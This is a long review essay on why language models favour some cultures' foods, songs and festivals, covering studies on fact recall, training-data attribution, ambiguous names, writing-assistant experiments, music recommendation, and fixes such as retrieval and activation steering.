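Early studies suggested that larger models would hardly help with rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia page views varied widely. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15 percent right, one with 20 billion got 16 percent, and GPT-3 got 19 percent.

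That conclusion no longer holds for newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished storing a fact from recalling it. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. It counts as recalled only if the model also answers four questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts.

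The table gives percentages for Gemini 3 Pro. "Reasoning" means that the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

| | Most viewed fifth of pages | Least viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storing and recalling a fact, because a fact counts as stored after one success in two tries and as recalled only after four in four. But they apply equally to famous and obscure pages, so they can't easily explain why the gap between the two groups grows from 5 points to 21. Guessing might explain some of that growth, because the passages, which average 116 words, can narrow down the answer, and a lucky guess counts as a stored fact. Calderon and colleagues did try to exclude facts that a model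 could guess.

Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the source text introduces two things. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts in the original order and 74 percent in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better in reverse. An article about a dish usually names the dish first and then says where and when people eat it, so a question that gives a country and asks for the dish probably reverses that order. If so, models will do worse on many open questions in tests such as BLEnD than on questions that name the item.

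These results cover only facts with a Wikipedia page, and many village festivals don't have one. A tester can still use the method when a model gets a question about such a festival wrong. The tester shows the model the start of a local article about the festival, stopping just before the answer, and separately repeats the question with reasoning switched on. If both attempts fail, the model has probably not learned the fact.

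Models also differ in how readily they answer. *Beyond Questions*, which asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, found that Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at low reasoning effort and 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 left 32 of 100 people blank but no more than 16 in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training made GPT-5.4 cautious about people.

The effect of popularity in that study varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2 was more precise about popular subjects, while Llama 4 Scout's precision stayed roughly flat, at 0.464, 0.430 and 0.434 from the least to the most popular group. Llama also produced less than a tenth of the reference facts at every popularity level, so its precision is based on few statements. Recall rose with popularity for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, partly because the prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or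 10 for less popular ones.

### Tracing foods and clothes to the training text

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, studied foods and clothes directly. They prompted OLMo-7B to complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures. They collected 300 completions per culture on each topic and used another model to pick out the foods and clothes.

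They then decided in three steps whether OLMo had memorised an item as part of a culture:

1. They found the training documents that link the item to the culture. A document counts if it names the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, with the item close enough for the model to read both at once (2,048 tokens). If it names the culture between half as often and equally often, the two names must be within two sentences of each other.

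2. They divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention a soup and 300 of them link it to Japan, Japan's score is 0.3.

3. They compared the scores of all the cultures for which OLMo had produced the item. A culture whose score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average counts as having a memorised link.

An item such as chicken or jeans counts as widespread if OLMo produced it for at least half of the cultures. An item counts as borrowed if OLMo memorised it for one culture and produced it for another, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. Most of the remaining items are more general versions of memorised ones ("grilled chicken" for the Indonesian *ayam goreng*) or variations on widespread ones.

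| Kind of item | Different foods (%) | Food responses (%) | Different clothes (%) | Clothing responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised for the culture | 46 | 4.1 | 26 | 0.8 |
| Widespread | 4.1 | 79.2 | 10.9 | 91.1 |
| Borrowed from another culture | counted as memorised | 11 | counted as memorised | 4 |
| General version of a memorised item | 31 | 4.9 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Variation on a widespread item | 8 | 0.1 | 33 | 0.2 |

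OLMo had memorised many foods but rarely produced them for the right culture. Cultures differed widely, with memorised foods making up 42 percent of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. Cultures that appear in more training documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Their items also turned up more often in responses about other cultures.

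Li and colleagues attribute the widespread items to their frequency in the training text. Almost all the widespread clothes appeared there at least a thousand times as often as the memorised ones. But a completion with jeans or a T-shirt is not necessarily a failure, because most neighbours wear them, whatever their culture. A prompt about what someone wears to a traditional wedding would make these answers easier to judge.

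The test for memorised links can miss strong links when several cultures share an item. Suppose OLMo produces a dish for ten cultures, and one scores 0.3 while the other nine score 0.01. The high score is 3 standard deviations above the average, so the link counts as memorised. If OLMo produces the dish for only seven cultures and the scores are otherwise the same, the high score is 2.4 standard deviations above the average and the link doesn't count. An item produced for six or seven cultures can never pass, however strong the evidence, though a separate rule covers items produced for five or fewer. The test also misses both links if two of the ten cultures score 0.3, because each score is then only 2 standard deviations above the average.

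Some of the "borrowed" items are correct answers. The study treats biryani as Indian, so it counts as borrowed for Pakistan, and the hijab as Iranian, so it counts as borrowed for Saudi Arabia. But Pakistanis eat biryani, and many Saudi women wear a hijab. The 11 percent figure for borrowed food is therefore probably higher than the true share of mistakes.

### Names that are also ordinary words

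How well models do with a name depends on more than exposure. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models did best with names that appear roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web collection, and worse with those that appear more than a million times. The drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

Many of the very frequent Arabic names are also everyday words. *Makloube*, for example, is an Arab dish, but the word also means "flipped". In Naous and Xu's example, a model asked to pick out the dish from a passage succeeded in English but failed in Arabic. It found "lasagna" in both languages, since that word has only one meaning. Among the most frequent Arab place names, most models recognised nearly 90 percent of those with a single meaning, but even the largest models barely reached 70 percent for those with several. Names that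 look like common words in Farsi, Urdu or other languages written in the Arabic script caused similar problems.

The way models divide text into tokens makes this worse. A frequent word often gets its own token, so the dish and the adjective have the same representation until the model processes the rest of the sentence. Models did better on names made up of several tokens.

These results partly reflect how occurrences are counted. Not all of a million occurrences of the word *makloube* refer to the dish, so the model's exposure to the dish may be modest. CPopQA's count of "Independence Day" has the same problem. To separate the effect of ambiguity from that of low exposure, researchers would have to compare ambiguous and unambiguous names whose items are the subject of equally many passages.

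Naous and Xu's comparison of languages is closer to an experiment, because they used the same items and translated the same passages. The table shows the percentage of times Llama-3.3-70B picked out the right name.

| Type of name | In Arabic: Arab / Western | In English: Arab / Western |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 / 95.6 | 98.6 / 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 / 77.4 | 99.9 / 99.1 |
| Food | 84.1 / 84.7 | 95.8 / 98.2 |
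| Drinks | 82.7 / 78.2 | 99.1 / 97.7 |

For places and women's names, the Western advantage nearly disappeared or reversed in English, which fits the explanation that ambiguous names cause it. For food there was hardly any gap in Arabic, and for drinks the Arab names did better. In another test, models had to choose an item for a sentence where only Arab items fit. Switching to English generally helped, but food and drink remained difficult in both languages, so ambiguous names can't be the main reason a model puts a Western dish into an Arab meal. Finding a name in a passage is also a different skill from knowing when people eat the dish.

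### What post-training adds and leaves out

A model might learn about many cultures in pretraining and lose some of that knowledge later. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, argue that cultural content shrinks sharply after pretraining. A language model labelled 5.6 million samples from public datasets, and these are the shares it marked as cultural:

| Dataset | Stage of training | Cultural (%) | Mathematics (%) |
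|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| Dolci Instruct | Instructions with answers | 12.1 | 42 |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences between answers | 17.9 | 4 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8 | 89 |

In Sahu and colleagues' figures, the cultural share is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data, although they describe a consistent decline from stage to stage. Differences in how much mathematics the datasets contain explain much of this. Within the humanities and arts, the cultural share falls at each stage, from 88 to 49, 36 and 26 percent, although the last figure comes from only 73 prompts.

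The drop after pretraining is hard to measure with these data. The pretraining sample has up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 in every other language, so it greatly over-represents small languages. The labels cover whole documents in pretraining but only the prompts in later stages, and a long web page is more likely to mention something cultural. The four datasets also come from different projects and do not trace the training of any one model.

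The cultural labels are uncertain too, because human annotators agreed only weakly on them, with scores between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The prompts labelled cultural include many translation requests, such as one for a Brazilian Portuguese version of the heading "Final confrontation between the knight and crescent king". The share of prompts labelled cultural is a weak guide to how often festivals or food appear in a model's training text.

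The small share of cultural examples in later training also doesn't show that a model forgets what it learned earlier, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure forgetting. They did continue training a 3.35-billion-parameter model on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset. If a shortage of such examples were limiting the model's knowledge of everyday items, its BLEnD score should have risen, but it fell by 0.8 points from 32.8. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the model was small and most of the prompts were translated from English. LocQA found that instruction-tuned models give more American answers than their base versions, but this is also inconclusive because tuned models list more answers in general.

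A better test would be to give copies of one model the same amount of post-training, but with different shares of cultural material, and ask each copy the same questions before and after. The questions should include both factual ones and open-ended requests, since post-training could change which items a model mentions by default without changing what it knows.

The labels are more informative about which countries the pretraining text covers. Among the Spanish-language documents marked as cultural and tied to a place, 31.5 percent concern Spain, 13.5 percent Mexico and 12.5 percent Argentina, although Mexico has more than twice as many people as Spain. These are three of the four countries that models favoured when LocQA's questions were in Spanish. The match supports the idea that exposure is a cause of regional defaults, but wealth and the size of a country's publishing industry could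 produce the same pattern.

### Where models use what they know about a country

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Their 9,261 scenarios concern social customs in 75 countries, such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present straight away. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers that researchers can record or change.

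When the prompt named no country, the models' advice matched the customs of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7–9 points. Adding "the United States" to the prompt also changed the models' internal state less than adding any other country, so the models seem to default to an American setting. All the prompts were in English, and testing them in Spanish or Hindi would show whether the default setting depends on the language of the prompt.

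To find where in a model the country matters, Arif and colleagues gave models false statements about a country's customs. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether the model would reject the statement. Naming the country improved the predictions only from the middle layers onwards, starting around layers 10 to 14 of 32 in Llama and 18 to 22 of 48 in Gemma. This shows where information about the country becomes relevant to the answer, but not where the model stores it.

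The researchers then blocked the models from using the false statement while answering. On questions that Llama had answered correctly when it saw only the country, it gave the right advice 25.5 percent of the time with the false statement and 88.9 percent of the time once the researchers blocked it. For Gemma, the figures were 17.6 and 85.7 percent. The models had retained the right answer, but the false statement overrode it. Blocking the statement in only four to six middle layers produced most of the overall improvement.

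This experiment doesn't show whether a famous festival overrides a local one in the same way when a model writes a list, because the competing information came from the prompt, not from training. A closer test would be to record how the model's internal state changes when a prompt names Peru, add that change while the model answers a prompt that names no country, and see whether Peruvian festivals appear.

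### Which causes rest on experiments

Exposure has the best experimental support, because Kandpal and colleagues removed every relevant document from the training text and saw accuracy fall. However, their experiment covers English trivia, and it doesn't show how much adding a few documents about a festival would improve a model's knowledge of it. For recall, Calderon and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models and showed that models can fail to produce facts they have learned. The link between these failures and page views is a correlation. Arif and colleagues changed the models' internal processing, but their result concerns customs and false statements.

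The evidence that ambiguous names matter is of intermediate strength. Translating the same passages into English allows a direct comparison, but translation changes more than the number of meanings a word has. The link between a culture's share of the training text and the foods a model memorises is only a correlation, as is the match between Spanish web pages and LocQA's favoured countries. The claim that post-training reduces cultural knowledge has the least support, because it rests mainly on a comparison of unrelated datasets, and the one small training experiment did not improve knowledge of everyday items.

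## Judging what one culture's dominance means for users

A model's bias toward one culture's items does more harm in tasks where users can't easily notice it. Someone who asks for party songs and gets only foreign ones can see the problem and ask again. But if the model replaces one dish with another when translating a menu, the reader may never find out.

### Recommending songs, food and celebrations

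Listing tests are the best guide to recommendations, because people who ask what to cook or play often don't mention their country. A biased model would give them a reasonable-looking list with few or no local items. Missing knowledge is a smaller problem for well-known items, since even in 2023 ChatGPT could fill such lists with local items when the request named the culture.

A streaming service can have a model describe a listener's taste and recommend songs that fit the description. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tried this with 64 employees of the French streaming company Deezer. Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote four profiles per person, using the titles, artists, genres and countries of 15 tracks the person had played often. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how well their own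 12 profiles and five written for other people matched their taste.

For all three models, profiles based on more rap got lower ratings and those based on more metal got higher ones, even after Sguerra and colleagues adjusted for listeners' long-term tastes. Profiles based on more American music also got higher ratings, but that analysis didn't include the adjustment. The researchers can't tell whether the models or the information about the tracks caused these differences.

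Listeners with mainstream tastes didn't rate their profiles significantly higher than other listeners did. But when the researchers used the profiles to pick songs, the picks more closely matched the listening of people who preferred popular tracks. Asking people whether a profile sounds right would have missed this disadvantage for everyone else.

One listener's data included 44 plays of artists from Puerto Rico, Colombia, Spain, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, and 31 plays of electronic tracks. DeepSeek described a strong preference for electronic music, plus pop with "elements of Latin influence", and the listener rated the profile 4. Gemini also put electronic music first but named Latin pop, reggaeton and Latin hip hop, and its profile got a 7. Llama's profile also stressed Latin America but got a 4, so the emphasis on Latin music can't fully explain the ratings.

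### Helping people write

A writing tool that completes sentences usually has no place for users to state their country, so the model's default matters more than in a chatbot. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested such a tool on 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave suggestions of up to ten words to 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, and the others wrote unaided.

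The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first public figure suggested to them.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program correctly identifies the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
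| Program correctly identifies the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

The suggestions clearly changed how people wrote. The emails mention few cultural items, and on them the program did little better than if it had always answered "Indian", which would have been right 55 percent of the time.

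The evidence that people chose different items is weak, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. If suggestions had no effect and three of the 60 Indians were going to choose sushi anyway, all three would be in the larger group about one time in five.

It is also uncertain whether the texts became more American or just more generic. With suggestions, Indians' texts moved toward Americans' unaided writing more than Americans' texts moved toward Indians', but both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). Indians also took more of their text from the model (53 percent, compared with 42 percent for Americans), which could explain part of the difference. Texts became more alike within each country too. Repeating the experiment with a model that defaults to Indian examples would help separate the two explanations.

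The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency is misleading. Suggestions cut the average writing time by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Americans showed a larger gain only when the researchers divided writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions, which lowers the score of anyone who accepts more of them.

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, reused these tasks with 149 Indians and Americans. They mainly tested whether a chart of the model's supposed values would make people rely on the model less, which it clearly did in only one of three versions. Among participants who saw no chart before writing, the model supplied 51 percent of the Indians' text and 22 percent of the Americans'. This confirms that Indians relied on the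 suggestions more, but because nobody in the study wrote unaided, it can't confirm that suggestions make Indian writing more American.

Whole drafts can change a person's style even more. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own language (*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*). Participants wrote the first unaided and could start the other two from AI drafts, one direct and one full of apologies and polite hedges. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' use of polite and indirect phrases by 3.7 per 100 words, and the polite draft raised the Americans' use by 4.9. Drafts in the style typical of the participants' own country changed it by about 0.5 or less.

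The important finding from Sakai and colleagues is that people sent culturally mismatched drafts nearly as they were. On average, at least 87 percent of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the finished email had roughly the draft's style. Sakai and colleagues also conclude that a mismatched draft has more influence, but this follows almost automatically from how little people edited, because a draft further from a person's usual style produced a bigger change.

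The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the drafts for maximum contrast. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all wrote much more indirectly and apologetically when the researchers prompted them in Japanese than when they prompted them in English. The study also covers only people who asked for both drafts, which 97 percent of the Japanese participants did but only 64 percent of the Americans.

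### Translating and explaining an item

In translation, the text already names the item, so the model's default country matters less than whether the model knows the item and can use that knowledge. Factual tests measure whether it knows the item, and translation tests such as the one by Yuan and colleagues measure both. If the model fails, the user would see a familiar substitute, like the banjo that replaced a pipa, or a misleading literal name, like the "morning tea" that confused Chen and Zhang's Australian viewers. Readers who need a translation are unlikely to notice such errors.

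Explanations can fail by leaving things out. Agarwal and colleagues compare two Indian participants' texts about Diwali. The one written unaided describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. The one written with suggestions mentions lamps and fireworks, but also describes Diwali as a time for family gatherings, new clothes and gifts, which would fit many festivals. None of this is false, so a test that checks only for errors would give it full marks. Residents could list the facts a good explanation needs, and a tester could count how many the model includes.

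The researchers' broader claim about lost detail needs a systematic count. They write that the texts written with suggestions didn't mention firecrackers, but their own example describes people setting off fireworks. They also report that these texts lacked regional varieties of biryani, but the example they print mentions Hyderabadi biryani.

### Using a model to study culture

Jiang and Joshi hoped that historians and social scientists could use models to explore patterns in large archives. Ranking tests and comparisons with exposure matter most for this use, because a researcher would see a ranking with no indication of which positions are guesses. GPT-3.5's holiday rankings matched the book counts only moderately, and OLMo's rankings of rare entities matched its own training text only loosely. The rankings are therefore least reliable for obscure items, where a historian is most likely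 to need help.

If the archive is available, counting is better because a count can cover just one decade or one country's publishers, whereas a model's weights combine text from many periods and places.

Some cultural quantities don't have a single correct value. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) analysed about 4 million Deezer streams from March 2019. French artists accounted for 34 percent of the French streams with a country label when the researchers classified artists by origin, and 50 percent when they classified them by where they mainly worked. If a language model gives only one percentage, users can't tell which definition it reflects.

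A model's survey answers may not predict what it writes, either. For their chart, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Most of GPT-4o's writing suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart.

Using a model only to suggest ideas is easier to defend, because people who know the subject decide which ones to use. Sakai and colleagues had Claude propose phrases that might signal an indirect style, and kept only those that two of the researchers independently judged suitable.

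### The case that dominance does harm

When one culture dominates a model's answers, users from other cultures have to do extra work. An American can ask for holiday ideas and get American ones, while a Peruvian has to add "in Peru" every time. This takes little effort once, but it adds up over years of use. In a sentence-completion tool, the user can supply the missing context only by typing more of the text. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions when the preceding words gave an Indian context.

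More seriously, people can't ask for things they have never heard of. If a chatbot leaves out a regional festival when a teenager asks for festival ideas, the teenager may not learn that it exists. If millions of people get similar lists, local festivals, foods and songs could lose visitors, customers and listeners.

The writing experiments showed short-term changes in wording but didn't follow people afterwards. The loss of visibility is still a prediction, and music streaming shows how hard it would be to establish. *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?* (Malik and Morrow, 2026) cites a report by the economist Will Page, which found that the number of Australian artists among the 10,000 most streamed in Australia fell by 30 percent between 2021 and 2024. Page blames recommendation algorithms that account for language but not geography. The models in LocQA similarly favoured some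 countries over others that share a language. But the fall alone doesn't show that the algorithms caused it, and findings about music recommendations may not apply to chatbots.

Matrosova and colleagues tested two standard recommendation algorithms. Whether an algorithm recommended more or less local music than people already played depended on the number of tracks it recommended, the countries in its training data and the definition of "local". Anyone who claims that chatbots make local items less visible would have to show that the result holds under similar changes.

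In the longest-term prediction, people publish text shaped by a model's preferences and developers train later models on it, creating a feedback loop. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this would entrench Western norms, but they did not measure it. Their results make the loop more plausible for style than for choice of festival or food, since the suggestions changed people's wording much more clearly than those choices. The loop would also depend on how much of this text people publish and how developers select their training data.

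### Whether foreign items are simply popular

A list full of American songs may be a fair answer if people in the user's country mostly listen to American songs, which can be checked against listening data. The piano-learning company Skoove analysed Spotify's weekly top 200 songs in 73 countries from May 2024 to July 2025, according to the American news outlet KRDO. The table combines Skoove's results, as given by KRDO, the data site Voronoi and the music blog Neon Music, with figures for wider streaming from Matrosova and colleagues and Luminate's music-industry *Midyear Report* (2026).

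| Country | Local share of Spotify's top 200 (%) | Local share of wider streaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 85 | 83.6 (2026) |
| Italy | 83 | |
| Japan | over 80 | |
| South Korea | 77 | |
| France | 60 | 34–50 (Deezer, 2019) |
| Germany | 48 | 30–40 (Deezer, 2019) |
| United Kingdom | 29 | |
| Spain | 28 | |
| United States | | about 67 (2026) |

The figures for Britain and Spain are doubtful because Neon Music describes Spain's share as the higher of the two. The Deezer ranges depend on how the researchers defined an artist's country and exclude streams without a country label.

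The reply works well for Britain, where most hits are foreign and American music is especially popular. It fails for India, Italy, Japan and South Korea. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 listed no local songs in their Japanese, Korean or German answers. If the lists had followed the charts, about eight of the ten songs in the Japanese answers and five of the ten in the German answers would have been local. Charts favour recent hits, and a request for ten songs might call for classics, but that can hardly explain why the lists had no local songs at all. The results are from 2023, and newer models may do better.

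Foreign hits also aren't necessarily American. The United States was among the five most common origins of hits in 70 of the 73 countries, according to Voronoi, but a country can rank fifth with a very small share. In Italy, all foreign countries together accounted for only 17 percent of hits. Luminate lists Spain among the three biggest importers of music from Puerto Rico, so some of Spain's foreign hits are probably in Spanish.

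A worldwide list of favourites is a poor guide to what is popular in a particular country. In *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures*, Bauer and Schedl (2019) analysed about 800 million plays by 53,000 users of the music site Last.fm and found that the most popular artists differed substantially between countries. Last.fm's users seem to have unusually international tastes. In Brazil, local music's share of streams was 2.5 times smaller on Last.fm than on Deezer, so differences between countries may be even larger among ordinary listeners.

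### Guessing who the user is

Even if local items are usually the better answer, a model has to work out which country is local to the user. Language is a weak clue because many countries can share the same one, and the Indian participants in the writing experiments all wrote in English.

Knowing a user's country isn't enough to predict what they like, either. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions, 11 chose a public figure who wasn't Indian and three chose Christmas. A participant in the study by Gao and colleagues named New Year's Eve as a favourite holiday, preferably on a beach in Goa. A tool that gave every Indian user Diwali and Bollywood would replace an American default with a stereotype. On Deezer, some people in France, Germany and Brazil played no local music and others played only local music, so a list that matched the national average would suit neither group.

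This objection is strongest for songs, food and other matters of taste. It is much weaker when someone asks which days are public holidays, because the answer depends on where they live, not on what they like.

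## Correcting the bias and testing the correction

Anyone can correct a model's default by naming the country a question is about. People who build services on a model can also have it look up facts. Steering a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, and changing the training data is mostly work for developers. Naming a country or steering can only bring out what a model has already learned, while looking up facts or changing the training data can supply facts it lacks.

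### Naming the country

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example about pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. Japanese people learning English often answer "green" when asked in English what colour a pumpkin is. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when asked in Japanese, answering "orange" and giving "green" only when the question mentioned Japan.

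To measure this, the researchers asked seven models each question in four ways: in English or the local language, and with or without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The local languages were Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most questions offered one American option and one local option, for example whiskey or rakı as the most common alcoholic drink "around here". The main result is the difference between two of the four conditions:

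gap = accuracy in English with the country named − accuracy in the local language without it.

The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and 22 for the larger Gemma 2 27B. For Llama 3.1, it was 37 points with 8 billion parameters and 20 with 70 billion. The largest gap was 68 points, for the small model Aya 8B in Bengali. The two conditions in the formula differ in language as well as context, so poor reading of Bengali alone will widen a model's gap. Comparing the conditions within one language would avoid this.

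The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. These are the percentages of local answers from Gemma 2 9B:

| Question | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Which city the user lives in | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| Which first name the user has | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| Questions adapted from CulturalBench | 75.2 | 86.0 |

Once the prompt includes "I live in Turkey", the model can rank Istanbul above Chicago just from which city is in Turkey. Questions about cities and names make up 60 percent of the test, so the headline figure overstates the benefit for someone asking about food or customs.

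The results don't show a simple American default either. In a version with one option from each of five countries, Gemma chose the American option for only 22 percent of the English questions that named no country, about the rate expected from guessing. Without context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the city questions and 32 percent of the name questions. Declining is sensible when a user the model knows nothing about asks where they live, but it would count as a failure on a test that credits only local answers.

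Putting a single local word in front of the question closed much of the gap. For Turkey, the researchers used "baklava", "lira", "Istanbul" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye). "Istanbul" gives away the answer to some of the city questions, but the gap shrank for every model and language. A user who has already mentioned a local dish may therefore not need to name the country.

Naming the country also made the models' writing more repetitive. Veselovsky and colleagues gave the models 24 writing tasks, such as a recipe for a local dish or a bedtime story, and ran each one 30 times with and without naming a country. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Gemma 2 9B's texts rose from 0.337 to 0.368. GPT-4o's rose from 0.317 to 0.324, a change within the margin of error.

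GPT-4o, acting as judge, also rated the texts with a named country as more stereotypical. Some increase was unavoidable, because a bedtime story with no connection to Turkey can hardly contain clichés about the country.

Another approach aims for answers that favour no culture. Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, had a model answer as five people from different parts of the world, revise each answer after reading the others, and merge the results. This takes eleven model calls instead of one. With GPT-4o in English, the share of answers rated unbiased by model judges rose from 47.6 to 57.6 percent. Neutral answers may suit a service that knows nothing about its users, but they don't help a Peruvian who wants Peruvian suggestions. Tan and colleagues also count an East Asian answer to a question in Chinese as biased, though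 many people who ask in Chinese would prefer one.

### Looking facts up

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or the web and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. This works very well when the collection contains the answer. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026) tested a small Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about Latin American music, food, crafts and other topics. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 60.2 to 93.4 percent. The collection contained the Spanish Wikipedia article behind every question, so this result is close to the best possible case.

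The added text means each question takes more computation to process. Prompts averaged 2,814 tokens with whole passages and 875 when the researchers stored the articles as short statements linking two things, a format called a knowledge graph. Overall accuracy with the graph was 89.7 percent. On food questions, accuracy was higher with the graph than with whole passages (93.0 percent compared with 87.4), possibly because many food articles use the same words and are easy to confuse.

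*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared web search with a purpose-built collection of cultural facts, using BLEnD's multiple-choice questions in English for ten countries. On the Ethiopian questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.3 percent right unaided, 62.9 percent with the best version of the collection and 74.2 percent with web search. One question asks for Ethiopia's most popular sports team. The unaided model chose Real Madrid, while web search found the correct answer, "coffee", which is short for the Ethiopian Coffee club.

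Some versions that used the collection also got this question right, although none of the retrieved passages mentioned the club. In one case, the only passage was about Ethiopian sport in general, and it may have steered the model away from foreign teams. Retrieval can therefore improve a score without supplying the missing fact. The collection was itself biased, since about a quarter of the entries from one of its four sources were about the United States.

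Retrieval helps much less with rarely documented facts. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local encyclopedias, archives, forums and folklore sites. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by four to five points but left DeepSeek V3.2 at 18.5 percent. DeepSeek got 39 percent of its answers right in the main test, so the search experiment seems to have used harder questions or different settings. The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the main test, because they couldn't connect it to the search system.

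Chen and colleagues say the gains were small because search engines index many local sources poorly and models sometimes fail to use the right passage when they have it. In a control experiment, models scored 21.1 percent on questions in the original language. Adding search raised the score to 25.9 percent, and translating the questions into English without search raised it almost as much, to 25.5 percent.

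A chatbot that searches only when its confidence is low may also miss the questions where search would help. Most of the models that Chen and colleagues checked were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when they reported more than 90 percent confidence.

Rewriting the search query won't help if the collection lacks the evidence, and, as *CORAL* (2026) points out, it can't correct a collection in which global sources crowd out local ones. Adding local documents is more promising. *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding* drew facts from 151 Indonesian journals. Combined with Indonesian Wikipedia, these facts gave 81.4 percent accuracy on a test of Indonesian culture, the best result on that test at the time. But the articles were all in Indonesian or English, while the country has more than 700 languages, and even a good set of journals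 will miss customs that nobody has written about.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess a person's nationality from a description such as "a fighter", where the only acceptable answer was that it was unsure. The model chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often with web search than without it. In a storytelling test, nine people from each of the ten countries rated stories set in their country, and neither search nor the collection made a significant difference to the ratings. With search, the model sometimes wrote a summary instead of a story, which lowered the ratings, so this experiment may understate how much cultural detail search added.

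### Steering a model's internal activity

Steering changes the numbers that make up a model's internal state while it writes. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded this state at the end of prompts that named a country and of matching prompts that didn't. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = average state with the country named − average state without it.

They then added it to the state as the model produced each new piece of text:

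new state = old state + *a* × *v*,

where *a* is the strength. In an invented example with only two numbers, the average state is (3, 1) with Turkey named and (1, 2) without, so *v* is (2, −1). At a strength of 2, an old state of (0, 4) becomes (4, 2).

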